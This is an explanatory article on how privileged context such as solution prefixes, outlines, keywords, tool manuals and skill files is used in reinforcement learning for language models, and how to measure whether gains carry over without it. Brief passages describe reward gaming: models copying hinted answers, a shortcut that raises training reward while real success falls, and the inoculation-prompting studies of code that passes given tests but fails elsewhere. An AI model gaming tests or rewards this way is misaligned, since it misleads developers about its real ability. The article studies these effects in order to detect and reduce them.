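# Reducing reliance on privileged context in reinforcement learning for language models

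## Why training uses context that will be missing in use

Privileged context is information that developers put into a language model's prompt during training but that the model will not have in use. It may be the first half of a worked solution, the name of a theorem, the manual for a piece of software, or instructions on how to approach a kind of task. Developers add it mainly in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts and so learns nothing from a task at which it never succeeds. The added context makes success possible, but the model may learn to succeed only when that context is there.

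### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It draws each token at random from a probability distribution that depends on the model's parameters and the text so far, so two runs on the same prompt usually give different answers. Reinforcement learning uses this variation by sampling answers, scoring them, and adjusting the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. A rollout is one complete answer or, when the model uses tools or acts in a simulated environment, one complete sequence of actions.

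In mathematics and programming, a simple program can score each rollout. It compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The score covers only the outcome, so a rollout with nine correct steps and an error in the tenth gets the same 0 as one with no correct steps.

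A raw score is not yet a good training signal, because a 1 means little on a task the model always solves and a great deal on one it almost never solves. The algorithm needs a baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method, gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, which learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and uses the average score of several answers to the same question. For each question the program samples a group of G rollouts, scores each one, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

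A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i and A_i is its advantage. The update raises the probability of every token in the rollout if A_i is positive and lowers it if A_i is negative, in proportion to the size of A_i. To keep training stable, the algorithm limits the size of each step and usually penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference model.

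Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If six of the eight succeed, each success gets +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with other answers to the same prompt, and that GRPO runs therefore often take many samples per prompt. The original DeepSeekMath run took 64.

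### Groups in which every rollout fails

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0, and by convention the program sets all the advantages to zero. The rewards then contribute nothing to the update, however long training goes on. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) call this the learning cliff in *Off-Context GRPO*. The rewards also contribute nothing when every rollout succeeds, but the model then has less left to learn.

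The trouble lies in the small sample and not in the task. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts could in principle improve on it, but a group of eight seldom contains the one good attempt. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability that a group contains both successes and failures, where p is the chance that a single rollout succeeds:

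1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

If a task has a plain success rate (s0, the chance of success from the prompt as users will give it) of 0.01, eight rollouts all fail with probability 0.99^8, or 0.923. Only 7.7% of groups, or roughly one in thirteen, contain a success and teach the model anything. If a hint raises the success rate to 0.4, the chance that all eight fail drops to 0.6^8, or 0.017, so 98.3% of groups contain a success. Nearly all of these groups also contain a failure, which makes them useful for training, because all eight rollouts succeed in only 0.07% of groups.

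The formula is symmetric around p = 0.5, where 99.2% of groups are mixed. At p = 0.99 the share falls back to about 7.7%, the same as at p = 0.01, so a hint that raises the success rate from 1% to 99% wastes as many groups as giving no hint.

The obvious alternative is to sample more rollouts, but this takes a lot of compute. As Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, the expected number of rollouts needed to get a rare answer is one divided by its probability, which is 100 rollouts at a probability of 0.01 but 2.5 at 0.4. With the plain prompt, a developer would need a group of about 407 rollouts to match the hinted group's 98.3% chance of producing the answer at least once. Larger groups also don't reliably improve results. Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO at several group sizes and measured how often it solved problems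 from five mathematics benchmarks in one attempt. Going from 8 rollouts to 32 raised the average score from 0.454 to 0.487 and used about four times as many tokens. With 64 rollouts the score was 0.451, no better than with 8, which they attribute to instability from increasing the group size.

Liao and colleagues gathered about 4,500 problems that a model had never solved during an earlier training run, and trained on only those, with 32 rollouts per problem. Without hints, accuracy on six benchmarks rose only slightly and then declined as training continued, which they attribute to the model overfitting to the few problems it could solve. Every kind of hint they tried gave better results than training without hints.

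One alternative to privileged context is to discard the uninformative groups and draw new problems, but Liao and colleagues observe that this shifts training toward easier material. Another is to train the model to reproduce expert solutions. This works even when the model never succeeds, but Agrawal and colleagues describe it as distorting the model's own style of reasoning and requiring extra machinery to keep training stable. Privileged context is gentler because it changes only the prompt, while the model still writes its own rollouts and the checker still applies the same test.

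### Kinds of privileged context

The most direct form is a solution prefix, the opening of a correct solution that the model then continues. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, Agrawal and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 0.091 with no prefix to 0.790 with the longest one. They also show how much hints for the same task can differ. For a proof that |a · b| ≤ ‖a‖‖b‖, a light hint only suggests considering the inequality ‖a − b‖² ≥ 0, while a heavy one gives every step for the model to copy.

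A plan reveals less than a full solution. Liao and colleagues have the model compress a reference solution into an outline of the procedure, which is added to the prompt when the model attempts the problem. A strategy keyword reveals almost nothing of the solution. Lee and colleagues attach a single phrase, such as "Generating functions" or "Pythagorean theorem", which a small commercial model proposes without solving the problem and nobody checks. Keywords are therefore easy to produce, even for problems without a written solution. They also serve a slightly different purpose, which is to vary the methods used across rollouts, since a model without them tends to repeat the same method.

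When a task consists of actions, the extra context can be a record of what a stronger model did. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained models on simulated customer service and travel planning. Providers of the strongest commercial models often hide the reasoning and reveal only the actions, so the researchers built their context from actions alone. In one version, the prompt contained every tool call with its arguments, such as a request for the account details of a named customer. In another, it contained only the names of the tools. In a third, the model being trained wrote itself a hint summarizing the successful run.

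Tool documentation is a different case, because a developer could supply it in use. *TInR* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this because manuals for thousands of tools do not fit into a prompt, and long prompts make every answer slower and more expensive. The model first learns to link each manual to a special token that stands for the tool, and to reproduce the manual from that token. It is then trained on worked examples that a larger model wrote with access to the manuals. The final stage, reinforcement learning with GRPO, uses no manuals, so the documentation is privileged context for the training process as a whole but not for the reinforcement learning. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) seeks the same saving with supervised training alone, and *Tool-to-Self* (2026) applies the idea to the outputs of image-analysis tools, which the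 model sees in training but not in use.

Behavioural instructions can also be given in training and left out in use. *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of "skill" files, which contain general advice on exploring and keeping track of the goal, plus action sequences for particular kinds of task. Training starts with all the files in the prompt and ends with none. Leaving them out can make the prompt much shorter. Before any training, adding skills to the prompt of a 3-billion-parameter model raised its success rate in a text-based game of household chores from 15.2% to 29.3%, but it also raised the average context at each step from about 1,210 tokens to 2,300. Lu and colleagues add that automatic retrieval will sometimes fetch the wrong skills.

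The context can be missing later for two reasons. A solution prefix cannot exist for a problem that nobody has solved yet, so a developer cannot supply one even if the model turns out to need it. A manual or a set of instructions can exist, but including it takes extra compute every time, so a developer may leave it out and restore it if the model turns out to need it.

Privileged context also does not always help. Penaloza and colleagues found that weaker models often struggled to use it and had to learn how. The guided success rate (s1, the chance of success with the context in the prompt) should therefore be measured before a run.

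### Two objectives

Adding context to the prompt changes what the training maximizes. For a task x, let s0(x) be the model's chance of success from the plain prompt and s1(x) its chance from the guided prompt, the same task with the context added. There are then two quantities that training could raise:

plain objective = average of s0(x) over all tasks

guided objective = average of s1(x) over all tasks

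The plain and guided objectives share the same tasks, checker and model parameters, and differ only in whether the prompt includes privileged context. Performance in use depends only on the plain objective, since users don't supply that context. But if the program samples rollouts from guided prompts and then applies GRPO as though those prompts were the real task, it optimizes the guided objective. Agrawal and colleagues call this mismatch the off-context problem.

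Although the guided objective is the wrong one to optimise, training on it often improves the model's performance under the plain prompt. The model uses the same parameters under both prompts, so where its likely answers overlap, an improvement under one prompt should carry over to the other. Agrawal and colleagues stress that this is an empirical hypothesis and is not guaranteed, and they construct a small example in which the best choice for the guided objective is useless under the plain prompt.

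If the hint includes the final answer, the model can bring s1 to 1 by copying it. Each successful rollout then makes copying more probable, while s0 stays where it was. A keyword like "Generating functions" gives the model no answer to copy, so it has to do the algebra to score, and skill at algebra should help without the keyword too. Most hints fall somewhere between these two cases. Training on plain prompts afterwards does not necessarily remove every trace of the context. In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) found that 12.2–46.0% of test runs still referred to a skill description that fine-tuning had left out.

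### Learning using privileged information

Giving a learner extra information only during training is an older idea than language models. Vapnik and Vashist (2009) developed it in *A new learning paradigm* as "learning using privileged information"; Vapnik had earlier written of "hidden" information. Their starting point was that teachers had almost no role in machine learning. In the standard setting, a learner receives pairs (x, y), an example and its correct label, whereas human teachers also offer explanations, comments and comparisons. In the new setting, the learner receives triplets (x, x*, y), where x* is additional information about the example. The goal is still to find the rule that predicts y from x with the fewest errors.

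*Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of a rule that must decide from the pixels of a biopsy image whether tissue is cancerous. Past cases also have a pathologist's written report, which can guide training even though no report will exist when a surgeon needs a quick decision. The extra information can be quite imprecise. In an experiment on telling handwritten fives from eights, described in Gavrilov's slides *SVM+* (2012), an expert wrote poetic descriptions of the digits, and the researchers turned them into 21 numerical features, including "aggressiveness" and "stability".

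In theory, the potential gain is large. With an ideal teacher, the bound on the excess error shrinks as 1/n for n training examples, compared with 1/√n in the ordinary case where no rule separates the classes perfectly. Vapnik and Izmailov illustrate the difference with 320 examples instead of 100,000 for bounds of the same order. They also concede that no real teacher can supply the ideal information, so these figures show the limit of the possible gain rather than an expected result.

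Penaloza and colleagues connect this work to language models. In Vapnik's method, the final rule takes only x as input, so it cannot come to depend on the privileged x*. A separate function uses x* to estimate how much error to tolerate on each training example, and it plays no part in later predictions. A language model, by contrast, reads the task and the hint together in one prompt and with the same parameters, and nothing in this setup prevents it from relying on the hint.

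### Where a developer can intervene

The remedies act at four points in a training run. One is the content of the context. Liao and colleagues grade their hints by how much of the reference solution they reveal, and a hint that reveals less gives the model less to rely on. Another is how often the context appears. Lee and colleagues omit it from some prompts at random, so the model does part of its training without the context, as it will have to in use.

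A developer can also keep the guided rollouts but compute the update differently. Agrawal and colleagues multiply each advantage by an importance weight, the probability of the text under the plain prompt divided by its probability under the guided prompt that produced it. A success that the model would have been very unlikely to reach without guidance then has little effect on the update. Finally, a developer can add a training signal separate from the reward. Penaloza and colleagues use a single model as both a teacher that sees the context and a student that does not, and train the student to match the teacher's token probabilities as well as to earn reward.

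A developer can combine these approaches. Lee and colleagues use keywords that reveal little, omit them from half of the rollouts in their best setting, and add a term to the update that raises the probability of successful answers under the plain prompt.

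## Checking whether success with the context carries over without it

Each of these remedies takes extra effort or compute, and a developer may need none of them if the skill a model learns from guided prompts carries over to the plain prompt. Experiments on hard mathematics problems found that much of this skill can carry over. But one can easily construct a case where none of it does, and models trained with half of each solution in the prompt have scored far worse without it. Developers have to measure how much carries over because it depends on the task, the hint and the model.

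### Training only on guided prompts

In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the name back-generalization for improvement on plain prompts when the model trains only on guided versions of the same problems. Their method, PrefixRL, samples the starting model on a hard problem until one rollout succeeds, then adds the opening part of that rollout to the problem as a hint. The model writes the rest. The update covers only the tokens after the hint, so the model is never trained to reproduce the hint itself.

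In a full PrefixRL run, three quarters of the prompts contain a prefix and one quarter are plain, so some of the gain on plain prompts may come from training on them directly rather than from back-generalization. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test in which every training prompt contained a prefix with a length inside a fixed band, and measured accuracy at every prefix length, including zero. When the band included fairly short prefixes, accuracy rose first near the trained lengths, then at shorter ones, and eventually on the plain prompt. When it included only very long prefixes, the gains took longer to reach the plain prompt but were measurable there after 800 training steps.

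Carry-over from guided prompts to plain ones depends on the parameters they share. If the model were a lookup table with a separate entry for every possible prefix, updating one entry would not change the others.

The model did more than copy its hints. On one problem, over half of the guided prompts mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at the start of training the model used it in about 90% of its guided answers. That share fell steadily during training, while a theorem of Dirichlet, initially used in fewer than 2% of answers, became more common. The answers the model gave without guidance changed in the same way. Setlur and colleagues tracked strategies by searching for keywords on only two problems, so this illustrates what can happen but not how often.

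They also tested how closely the context has to relate to the task, using three problems that the starting model almost never solved. They trained the model on one problem with a different problem (the companion) and its full solution in the prompt. When the same strategy solved both, the chance of at least one success in four attempts (pass@4) reached 63% on the training problem and 60% on the companion, although the reward never depended on solving the companion. Ordinary training on the first problem alone reached only 18%. When the two problems were unrelated, the companion made little difference.

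### Mixing guided and plain prompts

*POPE* (Privileged On-Policy Exploration; Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) takes its hints from existing solutions, such as those written by people. "On-policy" means that the current model generates the rollouts it learns from. The researchers collected problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they tried prefixes ending at evenly spaced points in the solution and kept the shortest that led to at least one success. If no prefix worked, they used a random one covering less than a quarter of the solution. The prefix stayed the same throughout training.

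In a POPE run, half of the hard-problem prompts are plain and half are guided by a partial solution. The guided prompts also instruct the model to study the partial solution, identify the steps already taken, and complete the solution from where it stops. This instruction matters because the model would seldom have written the partial solution itself and has to understand it before building on it.

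Qu and colleagues explain the carry-over by dividing a solution into reaching a promising intermediate point and finishing from there. Suppose the model reaches such a point from the plain prompt in 2% of rollouts and finishes from it 5% of the time. The plain success rate is then 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001, and about 0.8% of groups of eight rollouts contain a success. The hint places the model at the intermediate point, where it can practise finishing. If training raises the finishing rate to 60%, the plain success rate rises to 0.012 and 9.2% of plain groups contain a success, even though the model is no better at reaching the intermediate point. Training on these successes can then teach the model to reach that point more often.

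This explanation holds only if plain rollouts sometimes pass through states like those in guided rollouts. Qu and colleagues point out that models trained to reason at length often go back, check earlier steps and start again. In a guided rollout, this returns the model to states close to the original problem, which a plain rollout could plausibly reach too.

One experiment changed the instruction to tell the model to use the partial solution silently, without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it, and to begin at the next step. Success on guided prompts went up, but pass@32 on plain prompts ended lower than with the original instruction. The problems and hints were the same, so the wording of the instruction alone affected how much carried over. A developer who chose between the two instructions by guided success would have picked the one that carried over less.

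Setlur and colleagues doubt that joining separately learned parts fully explains why success carries over. In their experiments, the openings of plain answers changed along with the guided answers, although training had never covered those openings. They suggest that the update alters internal representations that both kinds of answer share. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that more will carry over when guided and plain rollouts are similar.

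The scores on POPE's hard problems, all from the plain prompt, support a real but uneven benefit:

| Training prompts | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| Hard problems, plain only | 13.6 | 32.9 |
| Hard problems, plain and guided | 15.5 | 42.5 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems, no guidance | 2.2 | 25.1 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems, with guidance | 14.0 | 36.4 |

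When the model trained only on hard problems, most of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy came without any hints. The untrained model solved 7.4% of these problems within 16 attempts when measured later, so the set was slightly easier than its selection rule implies. Once the model occasionally solves a problem, ordinary training can build on that success. Hints mattered much more when the training set also included easy problems. Training then tends to improve what the model can already do and neglect the rest, an effect called ray interference, which prompts with hints largely prevented.

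These scores are on the training problems, so they do not show that the skill extends to new ones, although the guided runs also scored higher on two recent mathematics competitions. The scores also do not measure back-generalization in the strict sense, because half of the hard-problem prompts were plain. The POPE and PrefixRL papers share an author and study similar models and problems, so they are not fully independent evidence.

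### A shortcut that only works with the hint

Agrawal and colleagues constructed a counterexample to the idea that success with a hint carries over without it. The model faces one problem and can choose between two methods. A shortcut always succeeds with the hint and never without it. A robust method succeeds with the same probability β, between 0 and 1, with or without the hint.

| Method | Success from the plain prompt | Success from the guided prompt |
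|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0 | 1 |
| Robust method | β | β |

Let θ be the probability that the model chooses the shortcut, and assume it is the same under both prompts. The two objectives are then:

plain objective = (1 − θ)β

guided objective = θ + (1 − θ)β

The plain objective falls as θ rises, so it is highest at θ = 0, where the model always uses the robust method. The guided objective rises with θ, because each switch to the shortcut raises the success rate from β to 1. It is highest at θ = 1, where the model always takes the shortcut and never succeeds from the plain prompt.

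If β = 0.3 and a model starts with θ = 0.2, its guided success rate is 0.44 and its plain success rate is 0.24. As training on guided prompts pushes θ to 1, the guided success rate, which is the training reward, rises to 1 while the plain success rate falls to 0. Someone who tracked only the training reward would miss this decline and think the run had succeeded.

Adding plain prompts does not always solve the problem. If half the prompts are plain, as in POPE, training maximizes the average of the two objectives, which is β + θ(0.5 − β). When β is below 0.5, this average still increases with θ, so training favors the shortcut. With β = 0.3, always taking the shortcut earns an average reward of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for always using the robust method. β is likely to be small on hard problems.

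The example depends on the model making the same choice under both prompts. A real language model can detect whether a hint is present, so it could learn the shortcut for guided prompts and keep the robust method for plain ones. Guided training would then have no effect on performance under the plain prompt.

A theorem by Setlur and colleagues seems to suggest that success with the context does carry over. They prove that any model that maximizes the combined reward on prefixed and plain prompts also maximizes the reward on plain prompts alone. The proof assumes that every prefix comes from a correct solution and that training could reach a model that always writes those solutions. Such a model earns the full reward on every prompt of both kinds, so a model that falls short on plain prompts cannot have the highest combined reward.

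Agrawal and colleagues' example violates that assumption because no mixture of the two methods always succeeds from the plain prompt. The theorem also describes the best possible model, which real training runs fall well short of. It doesn't cover training on guided prompts alone, and Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain back-generalization.

Some evidence suggests that carry-over is weaker in small models. When Agrawal and colleagues trained models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, some methods that optimize the guided objective ended about one percentage point below ordinary GRPO on average. These differences are small and come from a single run of each method, so they are a reason to check carry-over in a small model but don't establish a general rule.

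### What a context gap can and cannot prove

The context gap is a trained model's score with the context minus its score without it. In *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, Le, Hua and Chawla (2026) measured this gap for QuestA, a method that adds the first half of a reference solution to the prompt as a hint. They trained two Qwen3 base models on mathematics questions and then tested them on the same questions with and without the hint. Pass@8 was 27.34% lower without the hint for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 10.83% lower for the 4-billion-parameter one.

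These falls are almost certainly in percentage points, not relative terms. Elsewhere in the paper, a rise from 35.66 to 39.50 appears as a gain of 3.84%, which is the difference between the scores, whereas the relative gain would be 10.8%.

Le and colleagues interpret the gaps as a sign that the models rely on the hint as a crutch. That may be partly true, but half a solution also contains a lot of information. One of their examples asks how many "magic numbers" lie below 130, and the hint lists all nine, so the model only has to count them. Any solver would do better with that hint, however it had learned mathematics. Untrained models also have large gaps, such as the 70-point gain that Agrawal and colleagues measured with the longest solution prefix.

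A gap after training therefore reflects both the information in the hint and any dependence the model has learned. To find out whether the hints did harm, we can compare the model with one trained without them. Le and colleagues made this comparison on benchmarks where no model received a hint. The table gives average pass@8 for ordinary GRPO and QuestA, first on four sets of competition mathematics and then on two benchmarks further from the training data.

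| Model | Competitions: GRPO | Competitions: QuestA | Other: GRPO | Other: QuestA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 35.66 | 34.84 | 55.05 | 58.73 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50.54 | 49.89 | 66.86 | 67.16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16.97 | 18.23 | 16.96 | 17.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.29 | 29.73 | 32.74 | 33.11 |

The Qwen model with the 27-point gap scored 0.8 points lower than its never-hinted counterpart on competition problems and 3.7 points higher on the other benchmarks, so the large gap did not come with a large loss. But the hints helped little on competition problems, and the QuestA model trailed by about four points on the 2024 edition of one American competition.

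The gap narrowed when training also included plain prompts. Le and colleagues had the model write four answers with the hint and four without, instead of eight with it, and the gaps on the training questions shrank to 21.33 and 8.13 points. Average scores on competition problems were about one point higher than with QuestA, reaching 35.72 for the smaller Qwen model and 51.28 for the larger.

A steering vector recovered some of the hint's effect without the hint. The vector is a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations at one layer. It is trained so that the model, given only the plain prompt, becomes more likely to write the kind of answer it wrote with the hint. With the vector in place and no hint, the smaller model recovered 11.11 of the 21.33 points and the larger model recovered 4.51 of the 8.13. The same vector is used for every question, so it can hardly contain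 the facts in a particular hint. This suggests that roughly half of the gap came from a general change in how the model worked, which it could have made without being given any of the solution.

### A test procedure

Before training, the developer sets aside tasks that the run will never use, writes hints for them in the same way as for the training tasks, and measures the starting model's success rate with and without the hints. These two rates and the gap between them serve as the baseline. Testing on training tasks, as Le and colleagues did, is less informative because a model that has worked on a question repeatedly may have learned its answer rather than a method.

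During training, the developer should record the rewards for guided and plain prompts separately. If half the prompts are guided, a rise in average reward from 0.25 to 0.45 could mean that guided success has doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 while plain success has stayed at 0.1. If the run uses only guided prompts, the developer can test saved copies of the model on plain prompts at regular intervals. Intermediate hint lengths are worth testing too, because Setlur and colleagues saw gains spread gradually from the trained lengths to shorter ones. A flat plain score early in the run may only mean that the gains have not reached plain prompts yet.

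Another useful measure is the share of problems on which every rollout fails. Setlur and colleagues computed it only for plain prompts, where a decline means the model has started to solve new problems unaided. On guided prompts, it falls as soon as the hints make the problems easier. QuestA greatly reduced this share during training, but its models still had large gaps between guided and plain prompts afterwards.

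The last part is a control run with the same starting model, tasks and checker but no hints. The two runs should use similar amounts of compute. Le and colleagues gave every method eight rollouts per question, but QuestA still took about 12 hours on the smaller Qwen model compared with 10 for ordinary GRPO. Setlur and colleagues also included the compute used to find the successful rollouts they cut their prefixes from.

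Small test sets give noisy scores. With 200 tasks, one attempt at each and a true success rate of 30%, a score has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a three-point advantage could easily be due to chance. More tasks and several attempts at each reduce this error, and repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much the result varies between training runs.

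The main result is how the hinted run's plain score, measured without hints, compares with the control's. Suppose a model starts at 10% without hints and 40% with them, and a control run raises the plain score to 20%. If a hinted run ends at 30% without hints and 75% with them, the gap has grown from 30 points to 45, but the hints have helped because the plain score is higher than the control's. If it ends at 15% and 35%, the gap has shrunk to 20 points, but the model is worse than the control. When the plain score is disappointing, a wide gap shows that the model can do the task with the hint but hasn't learned to do it without. Reading some plain rollouts can then show whether the model refers to a hint that isn't there.

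### Using dependence on the prompt to contain bad behaviour

Developers sometimes want a model to show a learned behaviour only when the training prompt is present. Training data may teach an unwanted behaviour along with a useful skill, and removing that behaviour from the data can be difficult. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit instruction to the training prompts to produce the unwanted behaviour. Developers then leave the instruction out when they deploy the model, and the behaviour appears much less often than it would after ordinary training.

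In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts told the model to speak Spanish, it later answered in English without that instruction but still used capitals. The researchers propose that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The prompts didn't ask for capitals, so the model learned to use them as a general habit.

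Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. Asking for such code in the training prompts made the model less likely to write it when not asked, with little loss of useful skill. Instructions that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training also reduced it more after training.

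The same effect is a risk for developers who use hints. If a hint already accounts for most of a successful answer, the model may still need the hint to succeed after training. The parallel is only suggestive, because both papers trained models to reproduce fixed answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers.

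## Choosing how much the context reveals

The most direct way to limit dependence on a hint is to make the hint reveal less. Each extra line of a solution makes success more likely but leaves the model less to work out. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) compares this trade-off to the "assistance dilemma" in research on tutoring. Students who get too little help stay stuck, while those who get too much make less effort and learn less that they can apply elsewhere.

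### What a longer hint leaves to learn

Suppose a solution has five steps, and the model gets each one right 40% of the time, provided the earlier ones are right. Given only the prompt, it succeeds in 0.4^5, or about 1%, of rollouts. If a hint contains the first few steps, the model only has to write the rest.

| Steps in the hint | Guided success rate | Groups of eight with both successes and failures | Steps left to practise |
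|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 7.9% | 5 |
| 1 | 0.026 | 18.7% | 4 |
| 2 | 0.064 | 41.1% | 3 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 75.2% | 2 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 98.3% | 1 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0% | 0 |

The four-step hint produces the most mixed groups, but the model then practises only the last step. Even if it masters that step, its success rate on the plain prompt rises only to 0.4^4, or 2.6%. With a two-step hint, fewer than half the groups are mixed at first, but a model that masters the last three steps reaches 16% on the plain prompt. Real skills are less separable, since a model that improves at algebra in the last step will probably improve at it in the first step too.

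Even a model given the full solution sometimes fails. Agrawal and colleagues found that showing the full solution raised the success rate on hard MATH problems from 0.091 to 0.790. If every problem had these average rates, 53% of groups of eight would be mixed without a hint and 85% with the full solution. A developer who counted only mixed groups would prefer the full solution, although it leaves the model nothing to work out.

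A full solution also lets the model copy the answer. A rollout that copies it in a few tokens earns the same reward as a complete derivation, so the reward can be high even though the model has stopped reasoning. Education researchers call similar behavior in human students hint abuse.

Agrawal and colleagues word the prompt to try to prevent copying. When it includes only a prefix of the reference solution, they instruct the model to write its own solution without repeating the reference text. When it includes the full solution, they ask the model to rephrase the text and show the working. But a reward based on the final answer enforces neither instruction, so it makes sense to track the length of guided answers too. If the length falls sharply while the reward rises, the model is probably copying.

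### Finding the shortest prefix that works

One way to set the length is to use the shortest prefix that produces any success. Agrawal and colleagues collected 595 MATH problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 64 attempts, and cut each reference solution at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. For each problem, they sampled eight rollouts per prefix, starting with the shortest, and kept the first prefix that led to at least one success. They ran this search once, with the starting model, and then trained on each problem both with and without the chosen prefix. They also prefer short prefixes because a longer hint can make their corrected update noisier.

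Requiring one success in eight is a lenient test, and luck strongly affects which prefixes pass. A prefix with a true success rate of 5% passes 34% of the time, and one with a rate of 20% passes 83% of the time, so the search will often choose prefixes with success rates well below one half. The harm is limited because the training run samples 16 rollouts per prompt. Even at a 5% success rate, 56% of groups that size contain a success.

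A larger concern is that a prefix length chosen for the starting model may soon reveal more than the improved model needs. Agrawal and colleagues therefore also tried an adaptive version, in which the model first attempts the problem without a prefix at every training step, then with longer prefixes until a rollout succeeds. Over three benchmarks, the model's average single-attempt score was 30.8% with adaptive prefixes, 31.7% with fixed ones and 27.8% with ordinary GRPO. The adaptive version also used more compute than the fixed one. However, the fixed version trained on two prompts per problem and the adaptive version on one, for the same number of passes through the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting the length.

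The ranking reversed when written hints replaced prefixes. The hints came in five strengths, from comments on a failed attempt, through a numbered strategy, to a paraphrase of the whole solution. Averaged over five benchmarks, hints chosen during training gave 29.7%, ordinary GRPO 28.3%, and hints chosen beforehand 28.0%. The results for hints chosen beforehand varied widely between random seeds, so it is unclear from these experiments whether adapting the hint is worthwhile.

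Phan and colleagues adjust the hint length with less computation, once per pass through the data. They divide each solution into equal pieces and give no hints in the first pass. If no rollout solves a problem, the next pass reveals one more piece of its solution. If at least one does, the next pass hides a piece. With eight plain attempts per problem, the hint tends to shrink once the plain success rate exceeds 8.3%, because at least one success is then more likely than none. A guided answer enters the training data only if it gets a higher reward than every plain attempt at the same problem, and the model then learns to produce it from the plain prompt.

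### Summarizing the solution at different strengths

A prefix is a crude way to control how much of a solution the model sees, because the first fifth may contain only routine setup or may contain the one idea that makes the problem easy. Liao and colleagues' method, SAGE, instead uses outlines that the model writes for itself. Each outline is a shorter version of the reference solution that keeps some of its information and discards the rest. The outlines come in three strengths, with higher ones keeping more of the solution, and a strength of zero means no hint.

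Liao and colleagues aim for a guided success rate of one half, where mixed groups are most common. If a single hint gives a success rate of 0.5 on a problem, 99.2% of groups of eight are mixed. If the program instead alternates between a weak hint with a rate of 0.1 and a strong one with a rate of 0.9, the average rate is still 0.5, but only 57% of groups are mixed. Liao and colleagues therefore draw one hint per problem in each pass through the data, and every rollout in the group shares it.

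It also follows that no fixed hint can stay at one half while the model improves. In their tests on problems the model had never solved, new hints written by the current model gave the best results at every strength. Variety explains only part of this. Ten different hints per problem, written by the starting model before training, raised the score by 0.9 points over one fixed hint, and hints from the current model added another 2.0 points. Raising the strength only when weaker hints had failed also helped, giving an average accuracy of 59.2%, compared with 58.3% when every hint had the middle strength.

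A stronger model doesn't necessarily write better hints for training. Liao and colleagues also tested an existing method, Scaf-GRPO, with hints from the commercial model GPT-5.2. On mathematics, it scored 0.1 to 0.4 points below ordinary GRPO across three models, while SAGE scored 1.2 to 2.0 points above GRPO. Scaf-GRPO's answers also varied the least, possibly because the hints revealed too much. The two methods differ in more than their hints, though, since Scaf-GRPO mixes rollouts with and without hints in the same group.

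Withholding information also has a drawback, because the model may never solve some of the training problems. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model never produced a correct answer to 40.2% of them during ordinary GRPO. SAGE, which adds hints, reduced that share to 30.0%.

### Measuring how much a success relies on the hint

With a hint, a model can succeed half the time because the hint points it in a useful direction or because the hint gives it the decisive step. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* with a model that fails to simplify an expression. One hint suggests factoring the left-hand side, which the model could have thought of by itself. Another states that x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3), so the model no longer has to do the factoring.

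Their measure of this difference, hint reliance, compares how probable the same answer is under the two prompts:

reliance = log(probability under the guided prompt) − log(probability under the plain prompt)

An answer's reliance is the logarithm of its importance weight with the sign reversed. An answer that is equally probable under both prompts has a reliance of 0, and one that the hint makes 100 times more probable has a reliance of about 4.6. Computing reliance requires no new rollouts, because the model only has to score an existing answer under each prompt. The reliance of the hint, written ρ, is the average over all correct guided answers.

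Xia and colleagues prove that this average splits into two parts:

ρ = log(s1 / s0) + D

Here s1 and s0 are the guided and plain success rates. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the correct answers the model gives with the hint and those it gives without. D is never negative, and this yields a lower limit on the plain success rate:

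s0 ≥ s1 × e^(−ρ)

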